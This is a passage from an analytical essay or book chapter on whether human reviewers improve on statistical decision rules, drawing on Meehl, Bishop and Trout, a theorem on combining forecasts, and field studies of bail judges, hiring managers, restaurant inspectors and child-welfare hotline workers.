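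The lives of individual families may be nearly as hard to predict. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Matthew Salganik and colleagues, 2020) reports on the Fragile Families Challenge, which gave 160 research teams data on more than 4,000 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables collected between a child's birth and the age of nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades, eviction from the home and whether the main caregiver had lost a job. The organisers withheld some of the outcomes to test the predictions.

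The best models explained only about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. A simple formula with four variables did almost as well. Some of the remaining variation may depend on facts that the study didn't record, and some on events that had not yet happened. No social workers made predictions in the challenge, so it can't show how experts would have compared. It does show that a large data set and a sophisticated method don't guarantee much accuracy.

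When a rule is only slightly more accurate than a reviewer, the case for removing the reviewer is weaker, because his overrides tend to add fewer errors. Suppose the rule is right in 62 of 100 cases and the reviewer, working alone, would be right in 60. They disagree about 30 cases, of which the rule gets 16 right and the reviewer 14. If he overrides the rule every time they disagree, he adds two errors. If he overrides it in a random ten of the 30, he adds less than one on average. He would add more if he tended to override the rule when it was right. But if the rule is right in 80 cases and the reviewer in 60, following him every time adds 20 errors, and the other benefits of review would have to be much larger to justify it.

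If mandatory review adds even two mistakes per hundred decisions, an agency that decides 50,000 cases a year would make 1,000 more mistakes, and it would also have to pay the reviewers. A reviewer is also unlikely to catch a rule's errors if the outcome depends mostly on things that nobody can know in advance. An agency that wants to keep mandatory review for such decisions needs a reason other than accuracy.

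## When overriding a rule improves accuracy

Premise 3, that a reviewer who may override a rule does not raise its accuracy, can be false even if premise 1 is true. Suppose a rule gets 80 of 100 cases right and a reviewer working alone would get 60. If he overrides the rule in five cases, and the rule was wrong in all five, the two together get 85. The mistakes he would have made in the other 95 don't affect the result, because he left those cases to the rule.

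### The professor with a broken leg

Meehl gave the standard example in his 1954 book. A sociologist has an equation that predicts who will go to the cinema, and it gives a certain professor a .84 probability of going on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast, and nobody would stick with .84 after learning that. The equation leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to be worth including, but Grove and Meehl point out that many different facts are just as rare and could together affect a sizable share of cases.

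Most facts are less decisive than a hip cast. A .84 probability that the professor will go is odds of 5.25 to 1. Suppose the sociologist learns instead that the professor has had a tiring week, and that tiring weeks are twice as common among similar professors who stay at home as among those who go out. That halves the odds to about 2.6 to 1, which still leaves a 72% chance that he will go. To reverse the prediction, a fact would have to be more than 5.25 times as common among those who stay at home. If the equation had given a probability of .55, the tiring week would have reversed the prediction.

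Grove and Meehl warn against treating ordinary hunches as broken legs. Anyone can see that the professor is in a cast and predict how it will affect his evening plans. A parole board member who senses that a prisoner has changed may be wrong about the change, or about how much such changes reduce reoffending. Grove and Meehl say that someone who claims to spot exceptions has to count the correct predictions he overturned as well as the mistakes he corrected, and they think people tend to remember only the corrections.

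Grove and Meehl also argue that the studies comparing experts with rules already show whether experts improve accuracy by overriding a rule. Where an expert and a rule agree, they are equally accurate, so any difference between them must come from the cases where they disagree. If experts were usually right in those cases, they would be more accurate overall, and the studies show that they are not. Grove and Meehl conclude that experts tend to be wrong when they think they have spotted a "broken leg", an unusual fact that justifies overriding the rule.

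But they concede that most disagreements may have nothing to do with broken legs. Imagine a psychologist and a formula that disagree about 200 of 1,000 patients. In 20 of the 200, the psychologist noticed something rare, and he is right about 15 of them. In the other 180, he weighed the usual facts badly or inconsistently, and he is right about 72. Overall, he is right in 87 disagreements and the formula in 113. If he overrode the formula only in those 20 cases, he would be right about ten more patients than the formula. Goldberg's 29 judges rated their profiles without seeing any formula's answer, so their errors are weak evidence of what they would have done as reviewers.

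Grove and Meehl wrote in 1996 that they knew of no study that separated clinicians' deliberate exceptions to an equation from their other disagreements with it. If deliberate exceptions turn out to improve accuracy, Grove and Meehl would teach clinicians to follow the equation in general and set a high threshold for departing from it.

### How often an override has to be right

For yes-or-no predictions, overriding a wrong output always makes it right, and overriding a right output always makes it wrong. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the condition for improvement takes only a few steps:

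1. Let *a* be the rule's accuracy. In *N* cases it gets *aN* right and (1 – *a*)*N* wrong.
2. The reviewer overrides a share *h* of the wrong outputs and a share *f* of the right ones. He corrects *h*(1 – *a*)*N* errors and introduces *faN* new ones.
3. Accuracy rises only if *h*(1 – *a*) is greater than *fa*. In other words, more than half of his overrides have to be right.
4. Rearranged, *h*/*f* has to be greater than *a*/(1 – *a*).

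If the rule is right 80% of the time, the reviewer improves accuracy only if he overrides its wrong outputs at more than four times the rate at which he overrides its right ones. If the rule is right 95% of the time, the ratio must be more than 19.

If a rule gets 800 of 1,000 cases right, and a reviewer overrides it 100 times and is right 40 times, the rule and reviewer together get 800 + 40 – 60 = 780 right. Accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, even though the reviewer has real skill and can point to 40 people whom the rule would have got wrong. He overrode 20% of the rule's wrong outputs and only 7.5% of its right ones. If he had picked 100 cases at random, he would have been right about only 20 of them, and accuracy would have fallen to 74%.

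The same skill becomes less useful as rules improve. The last column of this table shows how a reviewer would do if he were always five times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one.

| Rule's accuracy | Ratio the reviewer has to exceed | Share of his overrides that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 1.5 | 77% |
| 80% | 4 | 56% |
| 90% | 9 | 36% |
| 95% | 19 | 21% |

The reviewer makes the first two rules more accurate and the others less accurate. An agency that found its reviewers helpful five years ago would therefore have to test them again after buying a better rule. His ratio might not stay at five, though. If the better rule's remaining mistakes mostly involve rare facts that it leaves out, they may be easier to spot than the old rule's mistakes.

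Overrides can be difficult to check because the decision itself may prevent the outcome from being observed, a problem known as selective labels. For example, a parole board that overrides a low risk score and keeps someone in prison never learns whether the score was right.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

The requirement that more than half of overrides be right changes if one kind of error does more harm than the other. If a right override prevents harm *c* and a wrong one causes harm *d*, overrides reduce total harm when more than *d*/(*c* + *d*) of them are right.

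Suppose again that releasing someone who goes on to offend is three times as bad as keeping a harmless person in prison. A reviewer who changes "release" to "detain" prevents three units of harm when he is right and causes one when he is wrong, so he reduces harm overall if he is right more than a quarter of the time. To reduce harm by changing "detain" to "release", he must be right more than three quarters of the time. If 40 of 100 overrides are right, the hit rate falls by the same amount in whichever direction they go, but total harm falls by 60 units if they all go towards detention (40 × 3 – 60) and rises by 140 if they all go towards release (60 × 3 – 40).

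A cautious reviewer's overrides may help only because they lower the cut-off for detention. Suppose the rule flags only people whose risk is above 50%. A reviewer could be right in 40 of 100 overrides just by detaining people the rule scores at 40%. The agency could get the same benefit by lowering the cut-off to 25%, which is the right level if a missed offender counts three times as heavily as a needless detention. After that change, the reviewer would have to find people whose risk is above 25% even though the rule puts it lower, and he would need information the rule doesn't use. A fair test of reviewers would therefore first set the cut-off to reflect that weighting.

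### Bishop and Trout on selective departures

In *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*, the philosophers Bishop and Trout argue generally against "selective defection", their term for departing from a rule in selected cases. They argue that if a rule is more reliable than an expert, it is more likely to be right when the two disagree, so someone who keeps substituting the expert's answer will be wrong more often in the long run. They accept that nobody should follow a rule in every conceivable case. One psychologist they know built a rule for predicting whether people convicted of child sexual abuse will reoffend, and he admitted that users should correct it if it gives a dead man a risk above zero. Except in such cases, they recommend resisting the urge to override a rule, even long after resisting stops feeling reasonable.

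Bishop and Trout's argument has the same gap as Grove and Meehl's. The rule is more likely to be right across all disagreements taken together, but it could still be wrong in most disagreements of a particular kind, as it was in the psychologist's 20 cases with a rare fact. Bishop and Trout therefore need to show that people cannot recognize the kinds of disagreement in which the rule is usually wrong.

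Part of their answer is that people too easily mistake a plausible story for knowledge. Americans buy more muscle cars, such as Mustangs and Camaros, in the southeast than in any other region. Most people readily explain this by the area's stock-car races and a hot-rod culture among poor rural men. But the typical buyer also cooks with a wok, eats oat-bran cereal and buys flowers for special occasions. A reviewer with a story about why an applicant is different will find it just as satisfying whether or not it is true.

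Like Dawes, Faust and Meehl, they make an exception for experts who have a well-supported theory of the outcome. Doctors can estimate how far a prostate cancer has spread by using a rule that combines the patient's age, a blood test, the biopsy grade and a scan. They understand why most of those facts matter, so they may have good grounds for thinking one of them is misleading in a particular patient. Rules that predict human behaviour seldom have such a theory behind them. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide adds up 12 facts about an offender, including maladjustment at elementary school and whether he lived apart from a parent before he was 16. Nobody can say exactly why most of these facts improve the prediction.

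But not knowing why a rule works is an odd reason to prefer one's own judgment. Bishop and Trout would therefore lean towards the guide even for violent offenders in India, where as far as they know nobody has tested it. If the decisions are important and there is time, they would first test both the guide and the experts on local cases.

Bishop and Trout also worry that someone who overrides a rule once for a good reason may find it easier to do so again for a bad one. They advise returning to the rule for the next case and building proven exceptions into it where that can be done simply.

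### Early experiments with the rule's answer in view

Bishop and Trout say that laboratory studies have confirmed their argument a number of times, but they cite only three works, one of which is a review. Dawes, Faust and Meehl had reached a similar conclusion in their 1989 article, where they wrote that clinicians left to themselves "apparently identify too many" exceptions (quoted in Hambrick, 1998).

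In one experiment, Goldberg gave judges his formula's answer for each MMPI profile and let them choose whether to use it. Every judge would have done better by always following the formula.

The other experiment, reported in *Clinical Detection of Intellectual Deterioration Associated with Brain Damage* (Leli and Filskov, 1984), used the intelligence-test results of 24 people, half of whom had brain damage confirmed by medical tests, surgery or an autopsy. Leli and Filskov's rule compared each person's IQ with the IQ expected from their education and occupation. It classified 20 of the 24 correctly (83%), and they had not used these cases to build it.

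Five clinical psychologists, with an average of almost 14 years' experience in such assessments, and five interns judged the same 24 cases. They judged them first alone, then again with the rule's answer printed on each sheet and a note that the rule had proved highly valid. The psychologists' score rose from 58% to 75%, and the interns' from 63% to 67%.

The psychologists were more accurate with the rule (75%) than without it (58%), but less accurate than the rule alone (83%). The gain over 58% is relevant to whether experts should be given a rule as advice. For mandatory review, 75% should be compared with 83%, since the rule would otherwise decide alone.

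That gap is only two cases out of 24, and it was not statistically significant. The scoring also counted against the experts, because Leli and Filskov gave a group credit for a case only if at least four of its five members got it right. Five people who were each right 75% of the time, and who made their mistakes independently, would score only about 63% on this measure. As individuals, two of the psychologists equalled the rule when they could see its answers, and a third beat it by one case. One intern had equalled the rule while working alone but did worse after seeing its answers. Everyone saw the cases without the rule first, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look.

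The experiment offers some evidence on whether people know when to override a rule. Participants rated how sure they were of each answer. For the five psychologists working alone, the correlation between confidence and being right averaged .13 and was not significant for any of them. It averaged .27 when they could see the rule's answer. Confidence would therefore have been a poor guide to when to override the rule.

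Two small experiments are weak support for a claim about reviewers in general. They were also artificial, because the participants saw only test results. They could not meet the patient and discover the equivalent of a hip cast, so their overrides had little chance of succeeding. Better evidence has since come from field records of judges, recruiters and officials, and from medical trials.

### A theorem about combining forecasts

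Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that no sensible procedure for combining a rule's probability with a reviewer's, such as averaging the two or following whichever is more confident, is safe in general. This is true even if both forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that of all the people to whom a forecaster gives a 25% risk of reoffending, 25% reoffend, and likewise for other probabilities. An agency therefore can't assume that combining the two probabilities is a safe alternative to relying on the reviewer's sense of when to step in.

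A made-up set of 19 parolees shows the difficulty.

| Parolees | Rule's forecast | Reviewer's forecast | Reoffend? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| 3 | 25% | 80% | No |
| 3 | 80% | 25% | No |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | Yes |

The rule and the reviewer are both calibrated. Each assigns an 80% risk of reoffending to 15 people, 12 of whom reoffend, and a 25% risk to four people, one of whom reoffends. If we predict reoffending whenever the estimated risk is above 50%, we get 15 of the 19 right with either set of estimates.

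If the agency averages the two forecasts, it gets 52.5% for each of the six people on whom the forecasters disagree. It therefore predicts that all six will reoffend, and it is wrong about all of them. It gets only 12 of the 19 right, fewer than either forecaster alone. Following the more confident forecaster gives the same result, since 80% is further from 50% than 25% is.

The theorem covers every procedure of this type, meaning any fixed way of turning the forecasters' probabilities into a yes or a no. Call a procedure reliable if it never does worse than the least accurate forecaster, whatever the population. Peng and colleagues prove that a reliable procedure has to follow the same forecaster every time, with an exception for cases in which another forecaster is completely certain. (When the chosen forecaster says exactly 50%, the procedure may give either answer, as long as it is always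 the same one.)

The proof works by building populations like the one in the table. If a procedure does not always follow the same forecaster, then for each forecaster it must give a different answer from his at some combination of probabilities. For each forecaster, Peng and colleagues construct a set of cases in which that combination occurs only when the procedure's answer is wrong, and add other cases to keep every forecaster calibrated. In that set the procedure does worse than the forecaster it disagreed with and no better than the others. Mixing these sets produces a population in which the procedure does worse than every forecaster.

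This result shows only that a population exists in which averaging fails, not that such populations are common. It also assumes that there are only two possible outcomes and that the two kinds of error are equally bad. If researchers score probability forecasts by squared error instead, the average can never do worse than the worse forecaster.

The most important assumption is that nobody has data on how the forecasters perform together. An agency with records of both forecasts and the outcomes in the table would soon notice that people do not reoffend when the forecasters disagree about them. By predicting "no" in every such case, it would get 18 of the 19 right. But it could not have worked out this policy just from knowing that each forecaster was calibrated, and in some other population the policy would do worse than either forecaster alone. Peng and colleagues note that methods that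 combine forecasts successfully rely either on such records or on forecasters whose errors are independent. An agency can't assume independence when the reviewer's and the rule's predictions are based on the same file.

A human reviewer can also draw on more than the two probabilities, and he needn't follow a fixed procedure. If he knows that the rule takes no account of broken legs, he knows something about when it will fail. The theorem's exception allows one forecaster to make the decisions while the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes. Strictly, though, the reviewer has to be certain, and Peng and colleagues stress that 95% is not enough. A reviewer may be right in 95% of all the cases where he feels 95% sure, but much less often in those where the rule disagrees with him. In the table, the reviewer's 80% forecasts were right 12 times out of 15 overall, but wrong all three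 times that the rule disagreed.

Feeling certain is not enough to justify overriding a rule either. Bishop and Trout describe a 1977 experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, who asked people about the most frequent causes of death in the United States and the odds that their answers were right. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time. At odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, they were still wrong at least 10% of the time.

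## Overrides by judges, recruiters and officials

Judges, recruiters and officials can learn things about a case that participants in the early experiments could not. Records of their decisions are therefore a fairer test of premise 3, that a reviewer who is allowed to override a rule does not raise its accuracy. Overrides seem to have made results worse in studies of bail, hiring and restaurant inspections, but staff at two child-protection agencies probably improved on the scores they saw.

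### Measuring bail judges' overrides

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges who decided 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores, one for missing court and one for being arrested again, and a recommendation to release or detain. The algorithm was a simple points score based on facts such as age at first arrest, past convictions and pending charges. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason. They did so in 18% of all cases, overriding 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

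The law in this city requires bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. Researchers therefore have a clear standard for judging the overrides, but they face two problems. They can't observe what detained defendants would have done if released (the problem of selective labels). And a judge may override the rule because she wants to release more people than it does, not because she disagrees about who is dangerous.

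Angelova and colleagues dealt with both problems by comparing each judge with the rule at that judge's own release rate. The numbers in this example are invented:

1. A judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 16% of the people she releases go on to commit misconduct.
2. The researchers find the score cut-off at which the rule would also release 80 of every 100.
3. They estimate how many people below that cut-off would commit misconduct if all of them went free. The court assigns cases more or less at random, so every judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Suppose that judges who release 80%, 90% and 95% of these low-scoring people see misconduct rates of 12%, 13% and 13.5%. Extending the line to 100% gives 14%.
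4. The judge's 16% is two percentage points worse than the rule's 14%.

A judge who ranked defendants by risk exactly as the rule does, but preferred to release more of them, would match the rule in step 4. She can do better or worse than the rule there only if she ranks defendants differently.

The weak point is the extension of the line in step 3. The line does not have to extend far, because many judges released nearly all the low-scoring defendants. The results also changed very little when the researchers stopped the line at the most lenient judge and assumed whatever was most favorable to the judges about the remaining defendants.

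### What the overrides did

The judges' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the rule's would have been at the same release rates, an increase of about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the rule (plus or minus about 12 points) and 10% did better. The share who did worse was 91% when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. It never fell below 74% when they looked separately at defendants of different races, ages, education levels and charges, so the judges probably weren't trading accuracy for leniency towards a particular group.

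About 69% of the judges did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of people at random. This estimate is much less certain, with a margin of error of nearly 30 points, but the overall figures point the same way. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. The researchers estimate that if everyone had gone free, the rate would have been 14.7%. For both numbers to be right, the people in jail must have been safer on average than the people the judges let out, with a misconduct rate of only about 9%. (An error of one point in the 14.7% would move that 9% by about six points, so it is a rough guide at best.)

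Money probably explains part of this. Judges could set bail, and the study counts anyone who couldn't pay it as detained. A poor defendant with a low risk may then stay in jail while a richer one with a higher risk goes home. That is a bad result, but it is partly a failure by judges to guess what defendants can afford.

This study comes close to the comparison that matters for mandatory review, because the rule and the judges released almost the same share of defendants. The rule recommended release in about 84% of cases, and the judges released 83%. However, the judges had little chance to learn anything new at the hearing. They generally made up their minds beforehand from the report, and the hearing was held by video link and usually lasted less than five minutes. They typically asked the defendant no questions, and the prosecutor was almost never there. A parole board that spends an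 hour with a prisoner might do better, although in the pooled studies, experts fell further behind rules when they had an interview to draw on.

### The judges who did better

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a group likely to do worse than the rule and a group with a better chance of beating it. The two groups overrode the rule about as often as each other, and for defendants with similar records. Models of each group's decisions, built from the facts that the rule also used, performed almost identically. But the better group outperformed its model, while the other group did worse than its own. The difference between the groups therefore seems to lie in how they used information that the rule left out.

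Some of that information was in the report. The worse judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact predicted misconduct very well. They were more likely to release people whose reports noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a witness, which did predict it. In a survey, the worse judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the better judges to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

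The worse judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed.

The better judges would be hard to identify in advance. Experience, sex, race, party and a law degree made no significant difference, though former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Past results were more useful. Judges' performance in the first half of their cases correlated at .64 with their performance in the second half, after allowing for statistical noise, which suggests that the better judges had real skill. But the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise for a court to decide reliably which judges should keep the power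 to override.

Some of the better judges' success may also have come from the conditions they set rather than from better prediction. They were 9 percentage points more likely to require treatment for drugs or alcohol and 13 points more likely to order supervision, while the worse judges relied more on money bail. If treatment and supervision reduce misconduct, a judge who orders them will see less of it even if she is no better at telling who is dangerous. A court could keep that benefit without letting judges override the decision to release.

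### Managers who hire against a test

Employers have a similar choice when they give managers an applicant's test results. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers learned whether each applicant was in the highest, middle or lowest group, and the firms encouraged them to consider this but let them decide (NBER, *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*). The researchers measured success by how long new employees stayed.

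New employees stayed about 15% longer after the firms introduced the test, a benefit of giving managers a test result rather than none. Hoffman and colleagues then examined whether the managers' exceptions helped, by comparing managers who often seemed to hire against the test with those who seldom did. Given similar applicants, the managers who made more exceptions ended up with worse employees on average. They should have ended up with better ones if they made exceptions because they had noticed something useful about an applicant.

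Managers were not randomly assigned to make more or fewer exceptions, so this conclusion depends on how similar their applicants were. Length of employment is also a narrow measure, since a manager might knowingly choose someone who will work hard for six months over someone who will do little for two years. But length of employment was the outcome the firms could most easily observe, and the managers' exceptions did not improve it.

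### Restaurant inspectors

*Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, describes how the inspections department of a large American city tried using data in early 2016 to decide which restaurants to visit. Each inspector first ranked the restaurants he intended to visit. The city then mixed these with restaurants selected using two rules, put the combined list in random order and asked him to work down it. One rule averaged each restaurant's past violations. The other was a machine-learning model that also used data from the customer-review website Yelp.

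The inspectors had time for only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists, so they had to choose which to visit. The table shows restaurants that only one method ranked in its top 20. The last column counts one point for a minor violation, two for a critical one and five for one likely to make people ill.

| Ranked in the top 20 by | Restaurants | Share inspected | Average points found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
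| Inspectors only | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Average of past violations only | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |
| Machine-learning model only | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |

Inspectors were twice as likely to visit restaurants they had picked themselves as those selected by the rules, even though the rules' selections had over 70% more violations. Each visit switched from an inspector's pick to a rule-selected restaurant would have found about five more violation points, equivalent to one more serious hazard. The simple average did about as well as the machine-learning model, though the sample of restaurants was too small to rule out a fairly large difference.

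When the city asked inspectors why they had skipped a restaurant, the most common reason was distance, but a restaurant chosen by the rules was often closer than the one they went to next. Inspectors also did not do significantly better at reaching restaurants that were overdue for inspection, had the most serious violations or had the most customer reviews. In the published version of the study, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) conclude a little more gently that inspectors overrode the rules partly to serve other goals, but did not improve the results.

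Dislike of algorithms is an unlikely explanation, because the city had not told the inspectors that an algorithm chose the extra restaurants. They seem to have trusted their own assumptions, for example that older restaurants, chains and seafood places are dirtier. The restaurants they favoured had been open for an average of 7.3 years, compared with 1.7 and 3.2 years for those chosen by the two rules.

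The study has no outcomes for the restaurants that inspectors skipped. If inspectors could tell that some of the restaurants the rules chose were clean, and skipped those, the table makes the rules look better than they were. Glaeser and colleagues found no sign that inspectors had visited only the restaurants the rules ranked highest, but inspectors could still have chosen restaurants using information the rules didn't use. Inspectors also ranked restaurants in the order they planned to visit them, which may not quite match where they expected to find violations.

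### A faulty score in Pittsburgh's child-abuse hotline

The best-known evidence in favour of overrides comes from a computer error at the child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. The hotline's call workers decide whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk to the children, based on records such as the family's past contact with the child welfare agency. If the score for the risk that a child will be removed from home is 18 or higher, they need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

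For some time, a fault gave the score wrong inputs, often by recording a zero where the family had a history. No agency could ethically do this as a planned experiment. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen.

The workers noticed many of the scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The investigators' findings support these choices. Of the families they visited in this range, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and 15% of the rest.

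The workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They overrode 34% of all displayed scores that called for an investigation, and 43% of those that called for one only because of the fault. A reviewer who overrides errors only slightly more often than correct outputs will not usually improve a rule that is right most of the time. The comparison is loose, though, because a correct score can still lead to the wrong decision about a family, and a faulty one to the right decision.

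De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well partly because they could still look up the family's records, which contained the history the score had lost. They had also learned the job before the score existed, an advantage that may not last. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child-abuse hotline workers, found that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than workers who had made such decisions before the tool arrived.

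This is good evidence that reviewers can catch faulty inputs, but weaker evidence that they can improve on a rule that is working properly. The researchers mostly measured success by how closely the workers' decisions matched the corrected score, and by that measure no reviewer could do better than the corrected rule. An automatic check for implausible inputs might have caught the error at less cost, but someone would have had to anticipate the need for it.

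### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, report a later trial that measured what happened to the children. They worked with a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Between November 2020 and March 2022, they randomly assigned 4,681 children, by household, to two groups. The teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child in only one of the groups. The score predicted whether the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. The teams did not have to use it, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they had it.

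Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a small change that just reached statistical significance (p = .046). The teams did not investigate more families, so the improvement seems to have come from better choices about which families to investigate. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited in the group with scores, compared with 6% in the other group.

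Surprisingly, the teams did not investigate more of the children with high scores. Grimon and Mills think the score saved them the work of piecing together a family's history, which left more time to discuss what the caller had just reported. The new report did not affect the score. A child with no history could therefore have a low score despite a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law required the teams to investigate. The score could also be high for a child with a long history when the caller had described nothing that the law counts as abuse. Some of the high-scoring children had also been investigated recently, so another investigation might have achieved little.

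The trial shows that people did better with the score than without it. Testing premise 3 would require comparing the teams to the score alone, but the county could not legally or practically let the score decide. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if it had, and concluded that the teams with the score probably did better than the score would have done alone. They also estimated that requiring the teams to investigate every child above some cut-off would not have helped.

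These estimates are plausible, but the score was easy to beat. It ignored the caller's allegation, the most important fact in each case, and it predicted placement in foster care when the teams needed to know which children an investigation would help. A rule that included the allegation would be stronger, but nobody could build one at the time because the written details of new reports did not reach the state computers that calculated the score. Language models can now read such reports, so the teams' advantage might shrink if an agency gave a model access to them.

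In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range but paid attention to extreme ones. That is sensible, since other evidence can more easily outweigh a middling prediction than an extreme one.

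### Who gets the blame

A reviewer's decision to override a rule may have little to do with whether he thinks the rule is wrong. Before June 2011, Kentucky judges received each defendant's risk level but no advice on how to act on it. A new law then added a recommendation not to require money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) compared the change in these cases with the change in high-risk cases, which got no such recommendation. She also compared defendants just above and just below the cut-off, before and after the law.

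After the legislature recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, judges became 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to do so, an increase of about half. The risk levels had not changed, so the judges had learned nothing new about the defendants. Albright attributes the increase to judges' fear of blame, since a judge who follows the recommendation can share the blame with the legislature if a released defendant commits a violent crime. The judges may also have taken the recommendation as a sign of what the legislature wanted, which would be hard to distinguish from fear of blame.

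In either case, an agency can change how often its reviewers override a rule without making them better at it. Reviewers are also blamed more for some mistakes than for others, because the public hears about the man who commits a murder on bail but not about the man who stayed in jail and would have harmed nobody. A reviewer who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to override "release" more readily than "detain", whatever the evidence. Fear of blame was evidently not the only influence on the judges in the mid-Atlantic city, since they overrode "detain" in about 9 of every 100 cases and "release" in about 10.

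Kentucky's recommendation also widened the gap between Black and white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges in places with more Black defendants were less likely to follow it. In Allegheny County, by contrast, call workers' overrides reduced the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated to 9%, from the 20% that the score alone would have produced, according to a study by Cheng and colleagues described in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026).

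### Reviewers who let errors through

Some reviewers follow a recommendation even when it is wrong. Bushway, Owens and Piehl studied Maryland's sentencing guidelines using cases in which the recommended sentence had been miscalculated. Albright reports that these mistakes changed the sentences judges imposed. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, the judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences.

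Other reviewers hardly react to the score at all. In an experiment at a selective American university during the 2022 admissions season, Lee and colleagues built two models that were about equally good at predicting whom the university would admit, and used each to score all 19,545 applicants from 1 to 10. The two scores differed for 73% of the applicants, by an average of about two points. Admissions officers saw only one of the scores for each applicant, chosen at random.

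Applicants who happened to get the higher score were only 0.42 percentage points more likely to be admitted, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .21). They would have had a clear advantage if the officers had simply followed the scores. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, and the result is compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to an increase of about one percentage point, which would mean a quarter more places. The officers were also free to use the score only to decide whose application to read first. The experiment therefore shows that a person can keep a model's arbitrary variation from having much effect on decisions, but not that the officers chose better students than the models would have.

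An experiment by Sele and Chugunova is more worrying for supporters of review. People monitoring an algorithm's recommendations were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate. Such reviewers would do better to intervene at random, because they would then catch the worst recommendations as often as the others.

Better rules may make reviewers less careful. In an experiment with recruiters, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found that they put in less effort when the AI assisting them was better. Checking less is reasonable when there are fewer mistakes to find, but an agency that adopts a better rule cannot assume its reviewers will keep catching the same share of errors. If they stop reading the files, they will miss the rare decisive facts, and catching those was the best argument for having reviewers.

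### Overriding too much and approving without scrutiny

Critics of human review complain both that reviewers override rules too often and that they approve whatever the rule recommends. These two failures affect accuracy differently.

| Reviewer | Overrides | Overrides that are right | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overrides too much | 180 | 72 | 764 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 800 |
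| Overrides selectively | 20 | 15 | 810 |

The first reviewer resembles the typical judge in the bail study. His review lowers accuracy, so premise 3 holds in its strong form. Under premise 4, the other benefits of his review would have to outweigh 36 extra mistakes. Some overrides may be justified even if they make outcomes worse. Lee and colleagues describe Stevenson and Doleac's finding that judges in Virginia were lenient to young defendants despite their high risk scores. Someone who thinks young people deserve less punishment can defend those decisions even if they led to more crime.

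The second reviewer makes premise 3 true only in its weak form. He adds no mistakes, but his time is wasted and the public is no longer justified in believing that somebody is checking. The Pennsylvania parole board, which almost never departed from its interviewers' recommendations, must have been close to this. Because the second reviewer may never have looked for a rule's errors, his record is no evidence that people can't spot them. The bail judges did try to spot them, so their record is better evidence.

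The third reviewer makes premise 3 false. The hotline workers in Allegheny County may have been like him when the score was faulty, and the teams in Colorado may have been too. In both places, staff had important information that the score lacked, and they knew or could find out what was missing.

Measures against one failure can make the other worse. If an agency requires a supervisor's approval for every override, it may prevent most of the first reviewer's 36 mistakes, but it may also deter the third reviewer from correcting the 15 errors he would otherwise have corrected. If it tells the second reviewer to show more independence, he may start making bad overrides, as the first does. The agency can't tell from the number of overrides which kind of reviewer it has, because someone who overrides 2% of cases could be choosing them well or badly. It has to record the reason for each override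 and, wherever the outcome becomes known, check whether the override was right.

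## Experts working with AI systems, chiefly in medicine

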